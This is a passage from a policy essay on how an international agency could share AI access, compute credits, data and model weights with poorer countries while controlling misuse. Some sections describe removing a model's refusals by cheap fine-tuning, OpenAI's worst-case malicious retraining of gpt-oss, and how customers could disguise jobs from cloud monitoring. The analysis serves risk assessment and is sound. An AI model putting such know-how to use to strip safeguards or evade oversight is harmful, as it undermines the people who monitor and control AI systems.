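Carl Robichaud, who worked on nuclear risks at the nonprofit Longview Philanthropy, similarly doubted in the 2023 CyberScoop article that there was a market failure for an agency to fix. He also noted that most countries value the IAEA for its help with things like radiotherapy and power plants. An AI agency would have trouble offering the same bargain, because a government that can buy access to a model with a credit card has little reason to accept inspections in return for it.

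Price is a weaker reason for an agency than it first appears. A monthly subscription is expensive for a person in a poor country, but a ministry can pay for each use instead. Providers charge by the token, and Fable 5.2 costs 8 dollars per million tokens of input and 40 dollars per million of output. Suppose a country's clinics ask a million questions a year, each with 3,000 tokens of notes and guidelines and a 500-token answer. The annual cost is

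(3,000 × 8) + (500 × 40) = 44,000 dollars

or about four cents a question. Some languages need more tokens than English to express the same thing, and a language that needed three times as many would raise the bill to 132,000 dollars. Long tasks by AI agents, which reread the same material many times, cost far more per task. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut its charge for such rereading by 75 percent in September. A donor could cover the clinics' bill with an ordinary grant, without a new agency.

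Other gaps are harder to close with a discount. Dennis and colleagues point out that people without computers, mobile coverage or a reliable connection will get less from AI, and cheaper tokens don't help a clinic that is offline. Companies also have little commercial reason to test medical advice in languages with few paying speakers. Sanctions and companies' security policies exclude some countries altogether. An agency could fund connections and language testing, but it could serve an excluded country only if the provider and the provider's government agreed.

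The objection is therefore right about general chatbots in well-connected countries that companies already serve. It is much weaker for specialists who need vetting and for governments that want guarantees about privacy and continued service. A small country has little power to negotiate such guarantees with a frontier developer. An agency buying for many countries might have more, and negotiating better contracts would be the most useful thing it could do.

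### Terms for an agency to settle

The agency first has to decide whether to offer a narrow application or a general assistant. A narrow application might let nurses ask only about national treatment guidelines. It offers fewer opportunities for misuse, and testers can check it thoroughly in the local language. It also may not need a frontier model. Fable cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models at launch, and it sends the most sensitive requests to them anyway, so an application that works well on the weaker model should use it. A general assistant helps with tasks that nobody planned for, which is much of AI's value, but it relies more heavily on the provider's filters. The agency could reasonably start with a few narrow applications and add a general assistant where institutions ask for one.

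Someone has to vet specialists. Anthropic developed its programme for biologists with the US government, which leaves foreign scientists dependent on Washington's approval. Recipient governments know their own laboratories better, but they should not decide alone. Anthropic cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably run offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and a government running one could approve its own weapons scientists. The agency could check institutions itself and let the provider refuse an applicant if it gives its reasons. A named person at each institution could then choose the individuals. Anthropic's discounted plan for scientists already does something similar, as the head of a verified laboratory adds its researchers. However, that plan does not unlock Fable for professional biology.

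Control of the logs involves a conflict between privacy and security. If the provider holds them, a foreign company may be able to read a health ministry's requests, including patient details. If the ministry holds them, it reviews its own conduct, which offers little protection when the ministry is the suspect. Keeping no logs protects privacy best but makes it much harder to detect an attack spread over weeks. One compromise is for the recipient to store the logs and review ordinary alerts, and for the agency to have the right to inspect the relevant records after a serious alert. The recipient would have to agree to this before the service began, and the storage would have to prevent it from deleting records early.

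The last term is advance notice of changes. The American order of June 2026 cut off every customer's access to Fable within hours, and no contract with Anthropic could have prevented that. The agency can still ask for several months' warning of commercial changes, such as higher prices or a model's retirement, and for prompt warning of filter changes that affect its applications. It can also ask the provider to switch users to a weaker model in an emergency instead of cutting them off. The agency should also keep a backup, either a second provider under a different government or a downloaded model good enough for the essential tasks, and practise switching to it before any clinic relies on the service.

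## Sharing computing time through credits

Hosted models suit people who need answers, but some recipients want to build something that no provider offers. A university might want to train a small model on local languages, or a weather office might want to adapt one to the storms in its region. Both need chips, so an agency can either ship chips to them or pay for time on chips that a provider keeps.

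A compute credit is a metered grant of computing time. The recipient gets an account with a fixed number of chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), connects over the internet and runs its own programs. Providers already count the hours to bill customers, so metering costs almost nothing, and closing the account ends the grant. If a donor ships a chip instead, it can't measure how much the chip is used or turn it off, and the new owner can use the chip for anything for years, or sell it.

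Canada had a similar choice with India. If it had offered Indian physicists time on its own NRX reactor instead of supplying a version for Trombay, it could have withdrawn the offer at any point, and the plutonium would have stayed in Canada. The physicists would still have kept what they learned. With credits, a recipient can usually also download the weights of any model it trains, and it keeps them even if the provider closes its account to stop further work.

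### From application to renewal

An agency could run a credit programme in seven steps:

1. **Apply.** The institution describes the project, the model it will start from, the data, the chip-hours it needs and its plans for the finished weights.
2. **Verify identity.** The agency confirms that the institution exists, finds out who controls it, and records a named person responsible for the account.
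3. **Set a cap.** The cap should cover total computing, the number of chips linked together at once, and the end date.
4. **Run.** The provider releases a small part of the grant first, so that both sides can find problems cheaply.
5. **Log.** The provider records the hours, the number of chips, and technical data such as power use.
6. **Review.** The agency compares the log with the application. If a project to adapt a small model occupies hundreds of chips for a month, somebody should ask why.
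7. **Renew or stop.** The agency gives notice and hears the recipient's side in ordinary cases, and suspends the account at once only for serious misuse.

### How far a million chip-hours goes

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second on the 16-bit numbers commonly used in training. Programs rarely keep a chip fully busy, so a utilisation of 40 percent is a reasonable assumption. One chip-hour then provides

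10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 operations

A grant of one million chip-hours, equivalent to 114 chips running all year, provides about 1.4 × 10^24 operations. Fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights on 300 million tokens takes

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 operations

or about nine chip-hours. The table compares this with larger jobs.

| Job | Operations | H100 chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
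| Fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight model on 300 million tokens | 1.3 × 10^19 | 9 |
| Training one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models from scratch | 2.3 × 10^22 | 16,000 |
| Reaching the 2023 US reporting threshold for biological models | 10^23 | 69,000 |
| Reaching the EU threshold for general models | 10^25 | 6.9 million |
| Reaching the American threshold for general models | 10^26 | 69 million |

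Recipients would have to pool about 70 grants of a million chip-hours each to reach 10^26 operations. They could use the grants one after another, with each recipient saving the partly trained model and passing it to the next. A limit of 1,000 linked chips would slow this down so much that the run would take almost eight years.

A million chip-hours is still far too much for some projects. A biological model trained with that much computing time would reach 14 times the 2023 reporting threshold. The cap should therefore depend on the project, and the agency should state it in operations rather than chip-hours, because newer chips do more operations in an hour than an H100 does.

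No useful cap can prevent a recipient from altering an existing model. The nine-hour job is about the same size as the retraining O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models. Even a trillion-weight model that uses every weight for every token would take only about 1,250 chip-hours to fine-tune on the same amount of text.

Someone who wants to remove a small model's protections doesn't need a grant, because the nine chip-hours required cost only 27 dollars at 3 dollars an hour. Training a large biological model for 69,000 chip-hours would cost over 200,000 dollars, so a grant could make much more difference. Reviewers should spend most of their time on projects like that, where the applicant lacks computing power.

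### What a provider can see without reading the data

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers act as intermediaries for AI regulators, as banks do for the authorities that fight money laundering. Providers would protect models from theft, keep records, check what customers tell them and cut off those who break the rules.

Providers already have much of the necessary information. They know which chips a customer has rented and for how long, and the customer can hardly falsify this because the provider controls the machines. Multiplying the hours by the chips' speed gives an upper limit on the size of any training run. Providers also monitor power use and the traffic between computers to keep the service working. A large training run tends to keep thousands of chips steadily busy, with heavy traffic between them and little to the outside.

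Researchers have trained software to recognise such patterns. Heim and colleagues describe one experiment in which the software told apart AI jobs using ten different model designs with 95 percent accuracy. They warn that the result may not carry over to commercial data centres, where programs and machines vary much more, and that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. A customer can also disguise a job, though this would probably slow it down.

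Without access to the customer's code or data, the provider cannot tell which model the customer is running, what texts it is learning from, or whether anyone has tested it for danger. A hospital adapting a model to read X-rays and a criminal removing a model's protections could produce similar logs. The provider might notice the customer moving a 14-gigabyte file out of the account. A 7-billion-weight model stored at 16 bits per weight is that size, but the file could just as well contain medical images.

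Confidential computing, which uses protected areas of a chip to hide a customer's data from the provider, might eventually narrow this gap. Heim and colleagues think that with more development it could let customers prove particular facts about a job, such as what kind of data it used, without revealing the rest. For now, an agency that wants to know more has to offer a managed service, in which recipients submit data for fine-tuning an approved model. The provider can then check both the data and the model, but the recipient loses privacy and the freedom to try anything unusual.

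Identity checks have a similar weakness, because customers can fake names, addresses and internet locations, and a well-funded customer can hide behind a shell company. For the largest users, Heim and colleagues suggest the checks that banks apply to risky clients, such as tracing who ultimately owns a company. They also want providers to use common reporting standards, because a developer could otherwise avoid notice by splitting a job among several providers. For the same reason, an agency that uses several providers needs one register of all its grants.

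### American rules on renting chips

The US Commerce Department proposed in early 2024 that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities. The proposal was still not final in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind much of it. Since then, American policy has focused on stopping China from renting chips it is not allowed to buy.

Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that the department had long treated cloud computing as outside its export rules, so a data centre in Malaysia, for example, could generally rent its chips to a Chinese company. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy institute IAPS, estimates that renting could raise China's access to advanced AI computing by about 60 percent in 2026.

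The department closed much of this gap with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced AI chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. A data centre abroad that starts serving such customers later also needs a licence. The rule gets round the department's old view of cloud services by controlling the chips and their use.

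The rule mainly targets China, but the embargoed countries also include some very poor ones, such as Haiti and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million on the department's performance scale for chips, or about 760 H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, that many chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule affects projects far smaller than a frontier training run.

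A million-hour grant spread evenly over a year would use 114 H100s and stay well below the threshold. A recipient that used up the grant in a month would need almost 1,400 H100s and exceed the threshold. The rule also counts linked data centres together, so an agency would have to track the combined size of its grants to institutions in these countries.

Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The details may change, because the department is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements could be challenged.

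Congress has been working on a more general law, the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department explicit authority over remote use of controlled technology. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). At the end of July the Senate had not yet voted on it, and the bill will lapse in early January 2027 if the current Congress does not pass it.

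The Senate version covers only rented computing infrastructure, on which customers run their own software. IAPS thinks this is too narrow, because a company could train the same model on a managed service. The House version appears to cover finished software too, so it could give the department authority over foreigners' use of hosted AI models. An agency that offered both credits and hosted access might then need American permission for both.

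A smaller bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the department. Two members of the House introduced it in June, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The department's licensing policy, published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, requires chip buyers in China to screen their customers rigorously and block unauthorised remote access. That leaves much of the checking to companies that the American government can't easily inspect.

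### Chips that report their location

Some American lawmakers want to make exported chips easier to track. A legislative text from the House Rules Committee (2025) would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before export, starting within a year of the law's passage. A House committee approved a related bill, the Chip Security Act, in March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) links the act's momentum to the indictment of a server company's co-founder for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to China. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that the Senate's annual defence bill would include the act, though that bill's fate was still uncertain.

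The leading method for checking a chip's location measures how long the chip takes to answer a server. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km, because the signal travels both ways. A server in Kuala Lumpur could use this to confirm that a chip was not in Beijing, more than 4,000 km away. A smuggler could make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but could not make it seem closer without copying the key. Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s.

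The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that these checks protect privacy and would let the United States approve more exports. They do reveal much less than a cloud provider's logs, but this means they cannot show who is using a chip or for what, and a chip that stays in its registered building can still serve a customer anywhere in the world.

Researchers have also proposed chips that stop working unless the owner regularly renews a licence, or that cannot link to more than a set number of other chips. These ideas are at an earlier stage. If they worked, a donor could ship a chip and still revoke its use, much as with a credit. But the recipient would own a machine that somebody abroad could switch off, and many governments want their own chips to avoid that.

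### Public computing schemes

Several governments already run something like a credit programme for their own researchers and companies.

| Scheme | Size | Price to the user | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's AI mission | About 38,000 chips of several kinds by late 2025 | About 65 rupees (75 US cents) per chip-hour | Indian start-ups, researchers and public bodies |
| US National AI Research Resource pilot | Launched in January 2024 with resources from 11 federal agencies and about 25 outside partners | Free | Researchers and teachers based in the United States |
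| European AI factories | 19 sites selected by October 2025; standard grants of up to 5,000 or 50,000 chip-hours, with more for large projects | Free for start-ups and small companies doing innovative work | European companies and researchers |

India's scheme is probably the most useful model for an agency. Private companies own the chips, and the government negotiates prices and pays part of the bill, so it can add suppliers without building data centres. At 65 rupees per chip-hour, a million chip-hours would cost a user about 750,000 dollars. The 38,000 chips are of different types and scattered among several companies, so nobody could easily combine them for a run of 10^26 operations. Even if they were all H100s in one building, such a run would take about 76 days.

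Europe's tiers let a newcomer start with a small grant and ask for more later. Even a modest cap in these tiers, 50,000 chip-hours, would be enough on H100s to train three models like O'Brien and colleagues' from scratch.

None of these three schemes helps a researcher in Malawi much. In 2025 Italy and the UN Development Programme opened an AI hub in Rome that works with African start-ups, including on access to computing. That year the African company Cassava also announced plans to install 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa and 12,000 in four other African countries. Cassava is a business, so an agency could buy credits from it but could not expect to get them free.

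Plans for a worldwide scheme are less advanced. In 2025, the UN Secretary-General proposed a voluntary fund for AI capacity, with an initial target of 1 to 3 billion dollars. Speakers in Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* discussed an alliance to share computing power, drawing on the example of Gavi, which pools money to buy vaccines for poor countries. The comparison works for bulk buying, but unlike vaccines, which health workers already know how to use, computing time is useful only to people with a project ready to run.

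Donors would also need an agreed way to value what they give. WATHI's *Unlocking AI capacity in low and middle income countries*, a brief addressed to the G20, recommends common methods for pricing donated computing, data and expert time. A company that gave a million chip-hours could value them at 3 dollars each and claim to have donated 3 million dollars. If the chips would otherwise have been idle, the gift would cost the company only the electricity. That would be about 140,000 dollars at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, if each chip used 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling. An agency should record donated computing by the number of operations delivered, and separately note whether recipients can use it at busy times.

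### Surveillance, cut-offs and unused hours

Logging gives a foreign provider information about a country's research even if nobody reads the data. A sudden rise in a defence ministry's use of computing time reveals that it has started something large. Heim and colleagues also acknowledge that some technical measurements could expose details of a customer's data. The agency can limit the damage by collecting only the measurements it needs, deleting them after a fixed period, and opening more detailed records only when it has a written reason.

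The power to revoke a grant also gives the supplier political influence. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful countries could use benefit-sharing to push weaker ones to adopt policies against their own interests. A laboratory that has built three years of work around one provider's machines is easy to threaten. The contract can reduce this risk by listing the grounds for suspension, allowing appeals, and letting the recipient retrieve its data and unfinished models unless they are the reason for the suspension.

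Using several suppliers protects against one supplier's bankruptcy or price increases, but much less against US government restrictions, because US export rules cover advanced chips made with American technology anywhere in the world. A provider in France and another in India may both depend on Nvidia chips, and therefore on decisions by the US Commerce Department. Chinese chips would reduce that dependence but create dependence on the Chinese government.

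An agency could also run its own centre. With 1,000 H100s it could provide almost 9 million chip-hours a year, and its own staff would hold the logs. But *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, examines the position of states that host computing power. The host could seize the machines or cut the electricity, so the agency would need a treaty protecting the site. It would also need chips, and since November exporters have needed an American licence to send advanced ones to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the recipient is a company with its headquarters in the United States. An agency-run centre would therefore protect recipients from a company's decisions more than from American policy. It makes sense for a few essential projects that need long-term guarantees, while commercial providers can handle most grants.

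Many recipients would be unable to use their computing hours. A health ministry whose records are on paper has nothing to train a model on, and a university without an experienced engineer can waste weeks on a program that keeps crashing. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, argues that heavily indebted governments have little money for expensive AI industrial policies and would do better to help businesses use existing AI. That is a good reason to prefer credits to a national data centre, and to ask whether a hosted application would meet the recipient's needs without either.

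Skills programmes can help, but the credit scheme should not reward waste. If hours expire at the end of the year, recipients will run pointless jobs to avoid losing them. The agency could release a grant in stages, starting with a few hundred chip-hours and an engineer's help, and add more once the recipient has a working program and usable data. It could return unspent hours to a common pool without counting them against the recipient's next application. It could also publish how many hours recipients used and how many projects they finished.

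## Sharing training, data and models that recipients keep

An agency can't take back a skill, a dataset or a downloaded model the way a provider can close a computing account, so it has to make its whole judgement before sharing them. The most important factor is how much general capability the transfer gives the recipient. A program that recognises diseased cassava leaves gives almost none, while the weights of a leading general model give nearly everything the model can do.

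### Systems built for one task

In the summer of 2025, 38 million Indian farmers received forecasts of when the rainy season would start, up to four weeks ahead, according to the University of Chicago's *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change*. Farmers need that date to decide what to plant and when. Earlier public forecasts either gave one date for the whole country or provided much less warning.

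India's agriculture ministry led the project, which blended two AI weather models. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) explains that developers usually train such models to be accurate across the whole globe over periods of less than a day. Researchers therefore first had to find out which ones could predict the monsoon's arrival. Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues point out in *Decision-oriented benchmarking of AI weather models for subseasonal monsoon onset forecasts* (2026) that the models are open-source, which lets a country adapt them to its own region.

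Few models seem safer to give away than this one. An army could use the forecasts, but it would probably gain little because armies already employ meteorologists. The benefit to farmers is uncertain, because the figure of 38 million counts everyone who received a forecast, whether or not their harvests improved.

Medicine and biology offer other examples. The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites AlphaFold, which has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Over 3 million researchers use the results in work such as designing drugs and vaccines. Radiologists have also used AI to detect breast cancer earlier. A diagnostic model is of little use to someone planning an attack, though it can miss a tumour or leak patient data.

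Researchers can look up AlphaFold's predictions in a public database without running the model. If an agency knows in advance which questions recipients will ask, it can publish the answers without sharing the model.

A narrow system can still be dangerous if its one task is dangerous. Developers tried to keep knowledge of viruses out of the genome model Evo 2, but retraining it with little compute restored some of that knowledge. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* also reports that the model's internal activity already contained useful signals about viruses, so researchers could extract some of them without retraining. Evo 2 has protective uses too. In *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026), researchers used it to search mixed DNA samples for features that matter to biosecurity. An agency should therefore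 put biological design and genome models through the same tests as general models.

### Data that outlasts the model

A good dataset can train this year's model and its successors. The UN panel's November 2026 brief on capacity-building finds that, of everything a country can invest in, data and its governance have the highest reuse value but currently attract the least investment (reported in Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity*, 2026). Recordings of a local language or labelled photographs of crops provide very little general capability, so an agency can share them freely once the people who supplied them agree.

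Patient records are an exception, because a leak can't be reversed. Laboratory measurements of what makes a virus spread or cause disease are another. Developers who filter a biology model's training data are trying to keep these measurements out, and an agency that published an organized collection of them would do the hardest part of retraining for anyone who wanted to misuse the model.

Data can also flow from poorer countries to richer ones. Jason Slater, who heads digital transformation and AI at the UN's industrial development agency, UNIDO, told China Economic Net in *New AI initiatives create 'window of opportunity' for developing countries* (2026) that developing countries have "a huge amount of untapped talent and data". Before collecting data, an agency should settle who may use it commercially. Otherwise a company could train a product on a country's medical images and then sell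 it to that country's hospitals.

### Routes that do not need a frontier model

The UN General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2 (South Centre, 2026). The panel's brief describes three routes to AI capacity: a country can use existing systems, run or adapt open models, or build its own. The panel thinks the choice should depend on the problem, the resources available and national priorities. It finds that countries can adapt language models at modest cost with an open model, rented compute and carefully chosen local data. An agency could supply the model, the data and credits for renting compute.

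The *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary by the UN Innovation Network, says the documented benefits in health and agriculture came from applications designed for specific tasks. It also warns of large performance gaps in many languages. A country could measure these gaps itself using test questions written with native speakers.

The brief argues convincingly that a sharing programme can help a country a lot without moving it towards the frontier. Its suggestion that countries on these routes can avoid many of AI's risks is less convincing. This is true for a crop-disease app, but an open general model carries most of the risks of a closed one, with fewer ways to control them. The panel also calls the effect of frontier models on national productivity uncertain. If that effect turns out to be large, countries that settled for narrower tools will have missed out on a lot.

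### Training programmes

Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The next day China pledged 5,000 AI training and seminar places for developing countries over five years.

That works out at 1,000 places a year. According to Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026), 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. If the places were split evenly among only those countries, each would get eight or nine. That could help a small ministry substantially, but it would not create a national AI industry. A place could mean anything from a short seminar to months in a laboratory, and the two carry very different risks.

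The UN's own efforts are scattered. Its report *Governing AI for Humanity* proposed a capacity development network, a global fund for AI and a global framework for data. Some courses already exist. *From an AI Revolution to Resolution* (Kumar, 2025) advertises a UN University course that teaches officials in developing countries about evaluating digital policies. In July UNIDO launched a framework, developed with China's Tsinghua University, to help countries assess how ready their industries are to adopt AI. When asked whether UN bodies would work with China's new organisation, Slater said they would be partners, but added, "We will observe, we will wait and see."

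### Which skills move a country towards the frontier

A course's title reveals little about its risk. An agency can grade courses by what graduates will be able to do.

| Skill | What it involves | What else the person needs | Does it move a country towards the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using models | Choosing a tool, giving it good instructions, checking its answers | An account | No |
| Adapting models | Fine-tuning an open model on local data | One machine with a few AI chips, and public software | Slightly |
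| Evaluating models | Measuring accuracy and bias, and testing for dangerous abilities | Good test questions, native speakers, subject experts | Hardly, except for the most demanding tests |
| Training large models | Preparing data in bulk and keeping thousands of chips working on one job | Tens of millions of chip-hours | Yes |

An agency needs almost no restrictions when it teaches people to use and adapt models. The methods for adapting a model to a language such as Wolof can also remove its refusals of harmful requests, but these methods are public, so a course teaches little that people couldn't already find.

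Evaluation deserves more money than it usually gets. The UN panel's preliminary report finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, so they depend on systems they cannot inspect. Some evaluations are harmless, such as checking whether a model gives sound medical advice in Amharic. But testing how much harm a model could do means trying to make it dangerous, which takes some of the same skills as training a leading model. Those tests should be run in a few secure institutes by staff the agency has vetted.

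Few people have experience training very large models, and they mostly pass it on in person, so placements inside frontier teams are the kind of training to restrict. IAEA training occasionally contributed to weapons work years later, and an AI agency would find it just as hard to keep track of its trainees. An experienced team still can't train a frontier model without enough chips, but it could use its skills if it got the chips later.

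### The marginal-risk test

Marginal risk is the harm people could do with a new model beyond what they could already do without it. Suppose the best downloadable model correctly answers 60 of 100 difficult laboratory questions and a new one answers 61. Releasing the new model adds very little risk, even if it is dangerous, because anyone who wanted to misuse it could already have downloaded the old one.

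Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend this comparison alongside worst-case tests in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, a company that publishes powerful open models. They observe that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available. They also explain that a recipient's lack of skill offers little protection, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, and an ordinary user then only has to download it.

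A developer has to measure what a skilled attacker could make a model do with access to its weights, because testing the model as released gives only a lower limit on that capability.

### OpenAI's attempt to build the worst version

OpenAI made such a measurement before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach the level of danger OpenAI calls "High", and whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. A model rated "High" in biology gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

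In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of chip time but could not train such a model from scratch. They then acted as the attacker, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods. They rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests until it refused almost none, and it kept its general ability. For biology, they also trained it on specialist questions and taught it to use a web browser better. For hacking, they trained it on 264 competition puzzles.

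The retrained model beat OpenAI's closed o3 model by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 below "High". In outside tests run with the biosecurity group SecureBio, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than the open model DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

Retraining barely improved the model's hacking. No model in the study could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Most failures had general causes, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching public code on a private machine might tolerate that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could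 not.

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little danger, and released it. The study clearly improved on the usual practice of reporting how often a model refuses bad requests. It probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over other open models, since Wallace and colleagues did not retrain those models. But it may also have underestimated what gpt-oss could do, because their training dataset was small and their tools were simple. Attackers also keep the weights and can try again whenever methods improve. OpenAI was judging its own product, though SecureBio's involvement helps.

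Researchers have since run similar tests on biological models, including Evo 2. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a separate study, reports that defences against malicious fine-tuning weaken as the fine-tuning continues, so a test that stops early can make a defence look stronger than it is.

### Choosing what to compare with

The result of a marginal-risk test depends heavily on the baseline. Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 is an example. The company announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding software vulnerabilities than planned. Vetted security partners then tested it, and wider access through a hosted service followed, according to Tse and colleagues. Z.AI published the weights two weeks after the announcement, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

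By Z.AI's figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on the CyberGym test of hacking ability, just above Anthropic's Fable 5 at 83.8. That small gap understates what the release added, because anyone could run GLM-5.3 without a filter, while Fable's users had to get past its filters. The best comparison in these figures is with Z.AI's previous model, GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can turn a flaw into an attack, the score rose sharply from 24.4 to 54.4, though GLM-5.3 remained behind the leading closed models at this task.

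The right baseline here is therefore the same one proposed for the control list, the best model anyone can already download. The agency should retrain both models in the same way, and count a closed model only to the extent that people can actually get dangerous help from it.

Even if each comparison is fair, the agency can end up approving a long series of small steps. If each of ten releases raised some dangerous ability by 5 percent over the one before, every release would look harmless, but the tenth would leave the ability 63 percent higher than at the start. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk too. The agency needs a fixed ceiling that no release may pass, whatever competitors have done. The ceiling could be, for example, meaningful help to a novice making a known biological weapon.

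### What recipients gain by holding the weights

Withholding technology can also do harm. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes how the Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than a century while women and babies died in difficult births. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit from advanced technology. They also give a partial answer to why donors shouldn't just send cash. They think technology can sometimes help people more than money, because aid often comes with conditions that distort how countries use the money.

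Their argument supports a claim to the benefits, but not necessarily to the weights. They list releasing models openly as one of several routes, along with free access and public services. Sharing forceps is also easy to justify, since hardly anyone could use them to hurt strangers.

Recipients can do some things with a downloaded model that they can't do with a hosted one. A hospital can keep patient records on its own computers, and a clinic without a reliable internet connection can keep using the model. A university can adapt the model to a language that no company finds profitable to support. AI models support only a small fraction of the more than 7,000 languages people speak, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*.

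Owners also take on work that a provider would otherwise do. They have to install any repairs themselves, as Tse and colleagues point out, and test the model's safety again after fine-tuning it. The largest models are also hard to run. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, nearly as much as three H100 chips have.

In most cases, recipients can get privacy, offline use and local languages from an already public model that is well behind the best, at almost no added risk. A rural clinic, for example, would have to use a smaller model anyway. The difficult requests will come from groups such as security teams, who may want a leading model on their own machines because they can't send their code to a foreign company.

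### Deciding on a request

An agency could put each request for a model through four steps, stopping at the first that settles it:

1. **Already public.** If anyone can download the same weights, supply them. The agency's money is better spent on helping recipients run, adapt and test the model. It should not pass on versions that someone has stripped of their protections.
2. **Narrow.** If the model does one task and experts find no serious way to misuse it, share the weights and the training data. Models that design or predict biological sequences go on to the next step.
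3. **Tested under retraining.** Have independent testers retrain the model with a realistic attacker's budget. Share it only if the result stays below the fixed ceiling and adds little to the best model already available for download.
4. **Withheld.** Keep the weights and offer hosted access, or publish the useful outputs.

The monsoon models would pass at the first step because they are already open. A new crop-disease model would pass at the second. A new general model would have to reach the third, and a model like Mythos 5 would almost certainly stop at the fourth.

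For borderline results, Tse and colleagues suggest intermediate options, such as letting approved users download the weights before the public can. The agency should be wary of treating this as a lasting compromise. If it gives the weights to fifty institutions and each has a 2 percent chance of leaking them in a year, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. The agency should approve a controlled download only if it would accept the model becoming public.

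## Answering demands for a country's own capability

Hosted models, computing credits and older downloadable models can give a country much of the benefit of AI, but some governments will still want the capability that suppliers withhold. Nuclear suppliers have faced the same demand for decades, often from governments that cite Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

### What Article IV covers

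Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons promise never to make or acquire them. Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, "without discrimination", as long as they keep that promise. It also commits all members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses.

Countries without nuclear weapons had to bargain for access to peaceful nuclear technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) recounts that by the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban transfers of weapons technology. Other governments objected to a treaty that would permanently divide countries into those with nuclear weapons and those without. From the second half of 1967, the superpowers revised the draft to include sharing peaceful technology.

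The treaty never mentions enrichment, so governments read Article IV in two ways. Some, including Iran and Saudi Arabia, hold that enriching uranium for reactors is part of producing nuclear energy, and that any member may do it under inspection. Saudi Arabia has insisted on keeping its full enrichment rights as a member of the treaty, according to J Street's *What to Know About the US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement*. American governments have long preferred a narrower reading, in which the article protects peaceful nuclear energy in general but gives no specific right to enrich.

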